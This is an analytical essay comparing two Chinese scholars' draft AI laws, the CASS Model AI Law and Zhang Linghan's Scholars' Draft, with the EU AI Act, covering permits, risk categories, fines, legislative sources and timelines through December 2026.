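# Chinese scholars' draft AI laws compared with the EU AI Act

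## The two Chinese drafts, their legal standing and the EU AI Act

China has no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. It regulates the technology through general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and narrower ministerial rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The European Union has a single general law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the EU AI Act), which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets duties for each level.

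Since 2023 two groups of Chinese legal scholars have written complete drafts of a Chinese AI law, neither of which has legal force. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first, the Model AI Law. Seven authors led by the law professor Zhang Linghan published the second, known from its subtitle as the Scholars' Draft. Commentators have compared both drafts with the EU AI Act because, like the Act, they impose their heaviest duties on a defined class of AI.

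### Who wrote the drafts

Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law appeared in August 2023. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office, led the team, which had been studying AI ethics review and regulation in China. The English version, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), has 73 articles and an editor's note describing the text as an unofficial scholars' draft. The draft centers on a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a government permit before anyone develops or provides them. The team issued version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* still includes the negative list, according to its published description.

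A digital law institute at East China University of Political Science and Law posted the Scholars' Draft on the messaging platform WeChat on 16 March 2024. The translation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists six legal academics from six universities and one engineer, Cheng Ying, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Zhang Linghan teaches at China University of Political Science and Law and was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to Global Times. The Chinese subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", describes the document more accurately than the introduction by its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They call it a preliminary draft of China's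 proposed AI law, which could suggest an early government bill. The draft reserves its extra duties for a category called "critical AI".

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. Two of the paper's authors, Lingfeng Zhu and Yue Zhu, have the same names as people credited on version 3.0 of the Model AI Law. If they are the same people, two of the Model AI Law's own contributors call it precautionary.

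### What becomes of scholars' drafts in China

When the Chinese government announces a law, groups of scholars sometimes write proposals for it. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum that Stanford's DigiChina project published alongside the CASS draft, Webster and Zhou explain that such proposals can feed directly into legislative work, and that their influence then shows in the official draft the legislature releases for public comment. The CASS team intended its draft to be used this way, and its explanatory note offers the text as a reference for legislative work.

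The process can also stall, as it did with personal information. A government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on a data protection law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. Officials did not resume the work until the late 2010s, when technology and the surrounding law had changed too much for the draft to be suitable. Little of the 2005 text is visible in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021.

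Scholars' proposals for new institutions have fared no better in that field. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, recalls that Zhou Hanhua also argued for a new agency for personal data. The 2021 law instead gave a coordinating role to the existing internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and supervision remains split among several ministries. The Model AI Law proposes a new National AI Office to avoid the same fragmentation, so this precedent is discouraging for its drafters. But it is only one precedent, and the AI drafts have so far waited three years, compared with sixteen for the personal data draft.

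### The official record to December 2026

A Chinese statute needs a vote of the National People's Congress (NPC) or, far more often, its Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, prepares many bills and publishes a legislative plan each year. TechNode (2023) reported that the 2023 plan included a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee, with no timetable. The 2024 plan listed the draft again as a preparatory item, but the 2025 plan did not include it.

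A July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, helps explain the disappearance. According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Wang told a conference in Beijing that China could lose its competitive position by pursuing safety excessively, and that it should not blindly follow other countries' legislation. Wang wanted a phased approach. Courts and legislators would first extend existing law through interpretation, local governments or the State Council would write rules for particular applications such as connected vehicles, and short targeted statutes would deal with urgent problems. Geopolitechs concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two to three years, and none has so far.

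The State Council and the Standing Committee both returned to the subject in their plans for the year, published on 11 May 2026. *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview feature in 法治日报 (Legal Daily), quotes both plans. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Under the Standing Committee's weaker wording, the responsible bodies should research and draft legislation, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. "Comprehensive legislation" is also a looser commitment than the named draft law of 2023 and 2024.

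Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, told the newspaper that the right moment for a comprehensive law depends on how well legislators understand AI's development, its industrial uses and existing rules, but he gave no date. The English excerpts, published in China Daily as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), argue for legislating sector by sector because industries differ so much in their risks that a general law tends towards "excessive generality". Researchers at CASS have thus both written a comprehensive draft and argued prominently for taking time over one.

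Officials have since spoken with more urgency. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports a briefing on 31 July by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Its headline promises faster progress on an "AI Law", but the remarks it quotes concern risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so the headline is weak evidence by itself. The commission's statement of 3 November is stronger evidence. In it, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and would separately improve the law on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the statement, added that China still had no unified national AI statute.

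The Standing Committee closed its session three days later. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, but these measures did not include an AI law.

In October 2026 Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three legislative and digital-law institutes released version 1.0 of a rival expert proposal. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) presents it as an answer to practical disputes over whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a language model's errors, and how the victim of a face-swap video can gather evidence. Scholars Caixin interviewed said it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance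 work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. A negative list with permits is one such pre-launch procedure, which suggests that the debate among Chinese scholars has shifted since 2023.

### How the EU AI Act sorts AI

The EU AI Act began as product-safety law, and the European Parliament then added a fundamental-rights agenda (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The "deployer", which uses the system professionally, has lighter duties.

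Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices. The original list of eight includes manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety uses. The police may use real-time biometric identification in public places only under narrow exceptions.

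Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs third-party assessment under them, such as a medical device or a lift. The second applies if the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception never applies to systems that profile people.

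Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before sale, they must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so a "high-risk" classification under the EU AI Act does not mean that a company needs a government permit.

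Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply at any risk level. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Systems that generate synthetic content must mark their output in machine-readable form, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Chun and colleagues mistakenly list deepfakes in general among the banned practices. Most remaining systems, such as spam filters, carry no specific duties.

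The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which others build. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules; the Council, which represents the member states, and Parliament added them later, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Article 53 requires providers to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with partial exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate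 others.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU has already amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com. It also added bans on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, which also gives a deadline for older generative systems. The law firm Cobalt notes that the general start date for Article 50 did not change.

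| Part of the EU AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 5, original eight bans | In application since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, two bans added in 2026 | In application since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | In application since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Article 50, transparency | In application since 2 August 2026; for the marking duty, generative systems already on the market then had until 2 December 2026 |
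| High-risk systems, Annex III | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The high-risk rules are the longest part of the EU AI Act and the natural counterpart to the negative list and to critical AI in the Chinese drafts. Comparing them with the drafts means comparing proposals with rules that have been enacted but do not yet apply to any company.

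### The dates side by side

| Date | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | State Council plan lists a draft AI law |
| August 2023 | | Model AI Law 1.0 |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a provisional agreement | |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act (13 March) | Scholars' Draft (16 March) |
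| April 2024 | | Model AI Law 2.0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 2025 | First duties apply | Model AI Law 3.0 |
| July 2026 | Omnibus amends the Act | |
| October 2026 | | Zhejiang University draft |

Timing limits what each draft could have borrowed. The CASS team had the Commission's 2021 proposal and the two negotiating positions, but no final text. The CASS draft's special duties for developers of foundation models cannot come from the Act's general-purpose chapter, because the negotiators had not yet agreed on one. They could have come from Parliament's position of June 2023, which contained duties for "foundation models", though the term was also common among AI researchers by then.

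Zhang Linghan's group had much more European material to draw on. It could not have written a law of more than ninety articles in the three days after the European Parliament's vote, but the December 2023 agreement had already settled the main European choices, and near-final texts were circulating early in 2024. The group therefore probably knew the Act's structure, even where the Scholars' Draft departs from it.

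Article 71 of the Model AI Law defines AI as automated systems with a degree of autonomy that influence "the physical or virtual environment" through prediction, recommendation or decision-making. The EU definition is very close, but the similarity is weaker evidence of EU influence than it seems, because the EU took its definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 2019 principles were also available to drafters in Beijing.

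## The Model AI Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

Article 23 of version 1.0 of the Model AI Law requires a permit for AI products and services on a negative list and a filing for all others. The term "negative list" comes from Chinese investment policy, where it names the restricted sectors and leaves the rest open. The CASS scheme is less liberal because providers must also file products that are not on the list. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to Webster and Zhou's DigiChina forum on the draft, describes listed services as "off-limits", but a company may develop and sell them once it has a permit.

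### From the negative list to a permit

Article 23 leaves it to the national AI regulator to draw up the list. The regulator must consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It must also consider how much it would harm national security, the public interest, the rights of individuals and organizations, or economic order if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI. Under Article 73, the regulator must publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect.

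Article 24 requires a permit before research and development as well as before provision. Under Article 25, an applicant must be a legal person established in China, so a foreign company could apply only through a Chinese entity. The person in charge must be a Chinese citizen, whereas the EU AI Act has no nationality condition. The applicant also needs specialist staff, systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds.

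Under Article 27, the regulator checks the papers within 10 working days and decides within 45 days of accepting the application. It can extend the decision period once, by 10 days. It must give written reasons for a refusal.

Each permit has a fixed term and scope. Article 29 requires the holder to apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. The EU AI Act likewise requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. The Model AI Law has no such exemption, which would burden companies that update their models every few weeks.

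Article 28 allows the regulator to suspend a permit if the holder breaks the law and has a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. The regulator may then revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline for corrections, or if another incident or penalty follows.

Filing is much less demanding. Article 44 gives a provider 10 working days after launch to submit its contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the authority issues a filing number within 30 working days, and the provider must display it. Companies that only develop AI do not file.

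### One product on both routes

Suppose that a company in Chengdu wants to build a chatbot that interviews applicants for factory jobs and ranks them for the employer.

If the negative list includes recruitment tools, the company needs a permit before its engineers start work. Article 26 requires the application to include a safety assessment report, a catalog of technical documents and a summary of logs. Most of this material requires a working system, which the company is not allowed to build until it has the permit. The draft has no simpler application for research and does not specify whether the company would need a second permit before launch. If the company later adapts the chatbot to rank applicants for office jobs and this changes the risk, it must apply again.

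If recruitment tools are not on the list, the company can build the chatbot without prior approval. It must test the chatbot for safety before launch but can file afterwards, so the chatbot could interview thousands of people before an official reads the self-assessment.

On either route, the company must tell applicants that they are talking to an AI and must audit the product at least every two years. Article 36 also gives "users" a right to an explanation when AI has a large impact on someone's interests. The user here is arguably the employer, so a rejected applicant may have no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final EU AI Act gives a similar right to the person whom the decision affects.

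Recruitment has been on the EU's high-risk list since the 2021 proposal. Under the EU AI Act, the company would assess the chatbot itself, register it in an EU database and start selling it without waiting for an official decision. For this product, the negative list is therefore stricter than the EU's high-risk regime, but the filing route involves less work before launch.

### Where the wording comes from

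The criteria for the negative list come almost entirely from China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. Article 21 of that law classifies data by its importance to economic and social development, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used it. Article 23 of the Model AI Law repeats this formula in the same order and mostly in the same Chinese words. It replaces data with AI, adds attacks to the list of threats, drops leaks from it, and adds economic order to the interests at stake. The Data Security Law also leaves officials to draw up a catalog of "important data" later, much as the Model AI Law would leave the negative list to the AI regulator.

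The EU uses quite different criteria to decide which AI is risky. Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list, and the 2021 proposal had a similar article. The factors include the system's purpose, how many people it could harm, how far they depend on its output and whether the harm is reversible. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organization behind the English translation, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the draft's risk-based approach "bears some resemblance" to the EU's. Both follow the general idea that riskier AI needs stricter rules.

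The borrowed test also suits data better than AI. Data usually causes harm when the wrong person obtains or changes it, whereas an AI system can cause harm while working as its owner intended. The recruitment chatbot could rank older applicants too low without anyone attacking it or obtaining it illegally. Unless the ranking breaks the law, the regulator has little reason under Article 23 to list the product, apart from its general importance.

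Zhou and Mingli Shi both criticized the draft for leaving the list undefined. Shi wrote that the draft lacks criteria. It does have some, but they are so broad that they would support almost any list, so Shi is right to warn that a long or vague list could hold back the technology the draft is supposed to promote. Costigan reports that Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that clear obligations improve the business environment. Companies would not get that clarity until the regulator published the list, whereas the EU put its list in the legislation.

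Other parts of the permit system also have Chinese sources. The conditions in Article 25 closely follow China's 2017 rules on licences for online news services, which also require a Chinese legal person, a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist staff, "secure and controllable" technical safeguards, and suitable premises and funds. The filing procedure, with its time limits of 10 and 30 working days, comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules require filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, but Article 44 drops this condition. The existing registry contained more than 2,500 algorithms by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, and requiring filing for all AI would make it far larger.

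Article 59 uses "negative list" in a different sense from Article 23, where the list covers products and services. Under Article 59, the regulator may put foreign organizations and individuals on a negative list if their AI activities harm Chinese citizens' rights, national security or the public interest, and may then restrict or ban their AI activities in China. The confusion probably arose because Article 59 adapts Article 42 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which provides for a list of foreign entities that may not receive Chinese personal data, but gives the list a new name.

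### Duties with counterparts in the EU AI Act

| Duty | Model AI Law 1.0 | EU proposal, 2021 | Final EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Art. 35: all providers | Art. 52: any risk level | Art. 50: any risk level |
| Risk management | Art. 38: all developers and providers | Art. 9: high-risk | Art. 9: high-risk |
| Local representative | Art. 41: foreign developers and providers whose AI affects Chinese interests | Art. 25: high-risk, if there is no importer | Art. 22: high-risk; Art. 54: general-purpose models |
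| Technical documentation | Arts. 42 and 50: negative list | Arts. 11 and 18: high-risk | Arts. 11 and 18: high-risk; Art. 53: general-purpose models |
| Quality management system | Arts. 42 and 50: negative list | Art. 17: high-risk | Art. 17: high-risk |
| Automatic logs | Art. 47: all providers | Arts. 12 and 20: high-risk | Arts. 12 and 19: high-risk |
| Human intervention | Art. 50: negative list | Art. 14: high-risk | Art. 14: high-risk |
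| Regulatory sandbox (supervised testing) | Art. 56: regulator must set one up | Art. 53: optional | Art. 57: at least one per member state |

All eight items were in the 2021 proposal, so the CASS team could have taken any of them from it. The best evidence of borrowing is in Article 35, which waives the notice when people can tell from the context that they are dealing with an AI. The 2021 proposal has nearly the same exception. The final Act changed the test to what is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, so the Chinese wording is closer to the proposal than to the final Act.

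The case for direct European influence on Article 41 is weaker. Its sentence on local representatives matches Article 53 of China's Personal Information Protection Law almost word for word. Article 53 resembles the EU's data protection regulation, so any European influence may have come through Chinese privacy law.

Like the EU AI Act, the draft requires quality management systems and technical documentation. Articles 42 and 50 require these to meet "the requirements of this law", but no article states those requirements. The EU AI Act lists thirteen elements of a quality management system and specifies in an annex what the documentation must contain. Chinese regulators would have to supply these details later, probably through technical standards. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to the DigiChina forum, noted that the draft often defers to standards and existing regulations.

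The draft is also broader than the EU AI Act, which limits most of these duties to high-risk systems. Under Articles 38 and 47, every provider in China would need a risk management system and automatic logs. A two-person company that sells a spam filter would have to comply and keep its risk records for at least three years.

The Model AI Law divides roles into developers, providers and users. The EU AI Act has providers and users (now "deployers") but no separate role for developers, so Dorwart was only partly right to write that it shares the draft's division. The Model AI Law gives separate duties to companies that only develop AI, and requires them to help providers with risk records and explanations. Qiheng Chen, writing in the same forum as Dorwart, considered this an improvement on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which treat both developers and providers as service providers.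 Chen thought the change would stop developers from using contracts or trade secrecy to avoid responsibility.

### Departures from the EU AI Act

The Model AI Law bans no uses of AI, as Dorwart pointed out. Even social scoring would need at most a permit. The draft prohibits certain content instead. Article 14 requires AI activities to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids generating material that incites subversion, damages the national image or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. The CASS team copied this list from the generative AI rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, the day version 1.0 appeared. Article 14 applies the list to all AI research, provision and use, rather than only to services for the public in China as those rules do.

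Another major difference is how the two texts treat research. The final EU AI Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The Model AI Law has no such exclusion, so a university laboratory would need a permit to work on anything on the negative list. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law wanted an AI law to cover the whole chain from development to use, but warned that applying it to pure research would burden many university laboratories and slow innovation. Han's argument appears in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays by Yang Jianjun and seven other authors in a Beihang University journal.

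Article 43 sets special duties for developers of foundation models, whether or not the models are on the negative list. Developers must manage security risks, models and data, publish fair rules for the companies that build on their models, and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent supervisory body, made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

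The wording of Article 43 suggests that it drew on Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to very large internet platforms, though the European Parliament's 2023 position is also a possible source. Fair rules, cutting off offenders, the outside body and the social responsibility report all appear in Article 58. The Model AI Law evidently treats foundation models as another kind of platform on which many businesses depend. Jason Zhou read Article 43, together with the articles on human control, as a sign that Chinese experts share international concerns about the most advanced AI. The duty to manage risks to national security partly supports this reading. But Article 43, unlike the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

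Article 12 puts the proposed National AI Office in charge of both AI development and regulation. In the EU, national authorities enforce most of the Act and the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Shi argued that the Chinese office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law must also limit the powers of existing agencies. The draft largely gives the office the powers it needs, since Article 51 allows it to write rules and investigate violations. But the draft does not limit the powers of existing agencies. Article 12 only requires other departments, including military ones, to cooperate within their existing responsibilities, so disputes over authority would probably continue.

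The fines draw on both Chinese and EU sources. For serious violations, Article 61 allows up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's turnover, and up to 1 million yuan for responsible individuals. All the amounts in yuan match Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, but that law sets the turnover limit at 5%. The 4% limit matches the EU proposal's limit for most violations, which the final Act reduced to 3%. The EU's maximum for prohibited practices rose from 6% to 7%, and the Chinese draft has no equivalent because it has no prohibited practices.

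The penalty chapter also contains errors that would matter in court. Article 63 sets penalties for work without a permit but cites Article 32, on public requests for clarification, apparently in place of Article 24. The general penalties in Article 61 apply to violations of Articles 34 to 51, so they don't cover the duty in Article 33 to test AI for safety before launch.

Under Article 69, a company can avoid administrative punishment if an evaluation finds its compliance program effective, and prosecutors may take such a program into account in criminal cases. Article 66 requires a developer or provider that breaches its duties and causes harm to pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The EU AI Act leaves compensation to other laws.

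### Changes in versions 2.0 and 3.0

The CASS team issued an interim version 1.1 in September 2023, and more institutions had joined by version 2.0. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0, who included government advisers on AI legislation, came from 20 academies and universities and one company.

The permit system changed little. The published description of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) still refers to licensing based on a negative list, and Zhou Hui, who led the team, wrote in the Beihang collection that permits should cover research as well as provision. Zhou also explained that the drafters did not want to grade AI by risk because the technology changes quickly and unclear grades would raise companies' costs and make planning harder. The same objection applies to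 the negative list, since companies cannot plan around a list that does not yet exist.

The filing requirement became lighter. According to Zhou Hui, only providers with more than a certain number of users need to file, so a small company with a new product would not have to file until it grew. This threshold is new. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's summary, highlights the separation of permits from filing as a way to avoid excessive burdens, but version 1.0 already had that separation. The threshold brings the draft closer to the EU AI Act, which leaves most low-risk systems alone, although the EU looks at how a system is used and the CASS team looks at how many people use it.

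Zhou Hui described a liability exemption for those who have exercised due diligence. According to Wang and colleagues, version 2.0 also added a committee of AI ethics experts, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety. Zhou Hui's essay goes further and proposes special AI zones, where cities would have more freedom to set their own rules.

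The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's research association on internet and information law, according to Legal Daily. This version kept the negative list, and its main change to liability was a "safe harbor" that limits the responsibility of generative AI providers. The published description of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* calls the safe harbor new and presents it as a way to balance innovation and accountability when it is unclear who or what caused the harm. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes it as an enhancement of an existing rule and specifies that it concerns infringement. MLex also reports that version 3.0 includes recommendations on the risks of AI in medicine and finance.

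Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers and gives rights to end users. The final EU AI Act, which was available to the team by then, extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Version 3.0 would also require officials to assess whether new and existing laws and policies still suit AI as the technology and its risks change. The EU has no close equivalent, since the AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act itself but not the rest of EU law.

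## The Scholars' Draft by Zhang Linghan and co-drafters

The Scholars' Draft has no negative list. A company can build and launch most AI products without approval, and the heaviest duties begin only if regulators later name the product "critical AI".

### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 lists four classes:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, such as the computer systems behind electricity, transport and finance
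- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters (the values a model learns in training) and scale of use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify

Regulators decide which products belong in these classes and announce the results (Article 62). Providers must register on a national platform within seven working days of receiving a notice (Article 53). Developers and providers must set up a specialized security body, appoint a person responsible for AI protection and publish that person's contact details (Article 52). They must assess the risks at least once a year and report to the regulator (Article 54), tell users about risks they discover (Article 55) and keep an emergency plan (Article 56). Officials assess critical AI regularly, inspect it at random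 and organize emergency drills.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that these duties arise only after designation, which keeps costs low while a product is new. Under the EU AI Act, providers decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and if it is, they must meet the requirements before selling it.

The Chengdu company's recruitment chatbot might never count as critical AI. The Chinese term in Article 50, 人身权益, refers to rights attached to the person rather than to property, and losing a job offer is mainly an economic loss. If the chatbot discriminated, a regulator could perhaps cite dignity to bring it into the category. Even if the chatbot isn't critical AI, Article 35 lets people whose interests it significantly affects demand an explanation and a new decision with human involvement. A rejected applicant would have a clearer remedy than under the Model AI Law.

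The Scholars' Draft is broader than the EU AI Act on infrastructure. The EU's high-risk list covers AI that works as a safety component of infrastructure such as roads and power supply. Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft covers any AI "applied to" critical infrastructure, which in China includes finance, so it could include a bank's customer-service chatbot.

### The Chinese sources of critical AI

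The category takes the Chinese word for "critical" in its name, and most of its duties, from China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure. Several of the duties closely match those in the regulations.

| Feature | Scholars' Draft | 2021 infrastructure regulations | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials identify what is covered and notify the company | Arts. 53 and 62 | Art. 10 | Providers classify their own systems |
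| Security measures planned, built and used together with the system | Art. 51 | Art. 12 | Art. 15 requires cybersecurity by design |
| Priority for "secure and trustworthy" equipment and services | Art. 51 | Art. 19 | No equivalent |
| Specialized security body | Art. 52 | Art. 14 | No equivalent |
| Risk assessment at least once a year | Art. 54 | Art. 17 | Art. 9 requires continuous risk management |
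| Report on mergers and dissolution | Art. 57 | Art. 21 | No equivalent |

The borrowing creates a timing problem. Article 51 requires companies to plan and build security measures alongside the critical AI itself, but a company may learn that its product is critical only after launch. This matters less for a power grid, whose operator can expect the designation. A start-up whose model suddenly becomes popular would have to add the measures afterwards, unless it had already prepared for a designation that might never have come.

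The other main source is the Personal Information Protection Law. The rules on the person responsible for AI protection follow Article 52 of that law, on data protection officers. The fines in Article 82 follow its Article 66, including the upper limit for serious violations of 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Both texts allow regulators to bar the people responsible from senior posts. The Scholars' Draft has a higher limit for an ordinary serious breach than the EU AI Act, whose limit for most violations is 3%. The draft is more lenient about minor breaches, since a company first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem, and pays a fine only if it refuses.

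As with the Model AI Law, some European influence may have come through Chinese privacy law, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 also has data protection officers and fines linked to turnover.

### Permits and regulators

Article 49 requires a permit only where another law or administrative regulation already requires one. It closely follows Article 23 of the 2023 rules on generative AI, including the sentence on foreign investment. Xu Xiaoben, one of the drafters, told Global Times that foreign companies would have no extra obligations beyond those in existing investment law. The Model AI Law, by contrast, allows only companies established in China to apply for its permits.

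Some products would still face checks before launch. The Scholars' Draft requires appropriate licences for self-driving vehicles and medical services. It also does not repeal existing rules under which generative AI services that can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Angela Huyue Zhang calls this a licensing requirement in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

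The draft creates no single regulator either. Article 58 sets up a national coordination mechanism without specifying who runs it, and Article 59 leaves supervision to existing ministries and local departments within their own fields. Article 59 follows the wording of Article 60 of the Personal Information Protection Law but omits that article's opening sentence, which puts the internet regulator in charge of coordination. The drafters may have wanted to avoid choosing between rival ministries.

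However, no ministry is the obvious regulator for a general-purpose model, because companies can use it in almost any industry. Cheng Ying, the engineer among the drafters, raised this problem in Beihang's May 2024 essay collection. Cheng noted that the British government had found general models hard to fit within any one regulator's remit. Cheng wanted the law to allow for changes to the coordinating bodies.

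### Cheng Ying's case for a Chinese approach

When the draft appeared, Cheng told Global Times that it offered "a Chinese solution" suited to China's values, regulatory system and industry. Cheng argued that it promotes industrial development, while the EU follows a traditional model of strict government control. The draft regulates only critical AI, whereas the EU has four risk levels. The draft also covers data use, intellectual property and particular industries, which Cheng said the EU AI Act does not address.

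The claim about development has good support in the text. Articles 14 to 31 promote computing infrastructure, public data, research and training, and this chapter has one more article than the chapter on companies' duties. Zhang Linghan explained the priority in the Beihang collection, writing that China is a "leading catcher-up" in AI and that its law should leave companies room for error. But under most of these articles, the state only "encourages" or "supports" something. The EU AI Act also has measures to support innovation, such as supervised testing, and the EU funds AI through separate programs.

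Cheng's claim that only critical AI is regulated is wrong. Articles 41 to 48 apply to AI in general:

- Developers and providers must take security measures, keep logs and assess risks before launch, including bias and the effect on individual rights. They must keep the assessment for at least three years.
- They must report major security incidents.
- Developers must improve the quality of their training data.
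- Providers must add invisible labels to content, and visible ones where the public might be misled. They must also act against users who break the law and report them.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the seller of a spam filter would have to carry out a risk assessment. Article 41 reduces the burden by requiring security measures to be proportionate to the risk and the cost. Even so, the draft imposes more duties for ordinary AI than the EU AI Act does.

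The contrast with the EU's four levels is also weak. Article 61 requires regulators to grade all AI by its importance and potential harm, using criteria similar to those in the Data Security Law. It doesn't fix the number of grades, so regulators could create four or more.

Cheng's own essay, two months after the interview, further weakens the contrast. In it, Cheng explained that most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk AI, and that the Act concentrates on general-purpose models with systemic risk rather than all such models. Cheng now cited this as a reason for China to regulate selectively. Cheng also praised the EU's concessions to small companies and recommended simpler filing for them in China. The Scholars' Draft promises small companies access to computing power and data but does not reduce their duties.

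### Training data and intellectual property

The claim about data and intellectual property is partly right. Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, wrote in the same collection that the EU AI Act has explicit rules on data governance and leaves other questions to the GDPR. The Act also sets copyright duties for general-purpose models, but unlike the Scholars' Draft, it does not specify when a developer may train on someone else's work.

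Article 24 of the draft lets developers use copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose or function, does not affect the data's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The last two conditions come from Article 24 of China's Copyright Law. The first resembles the American idea of "transformative" use, which Cheng's essay mentions.

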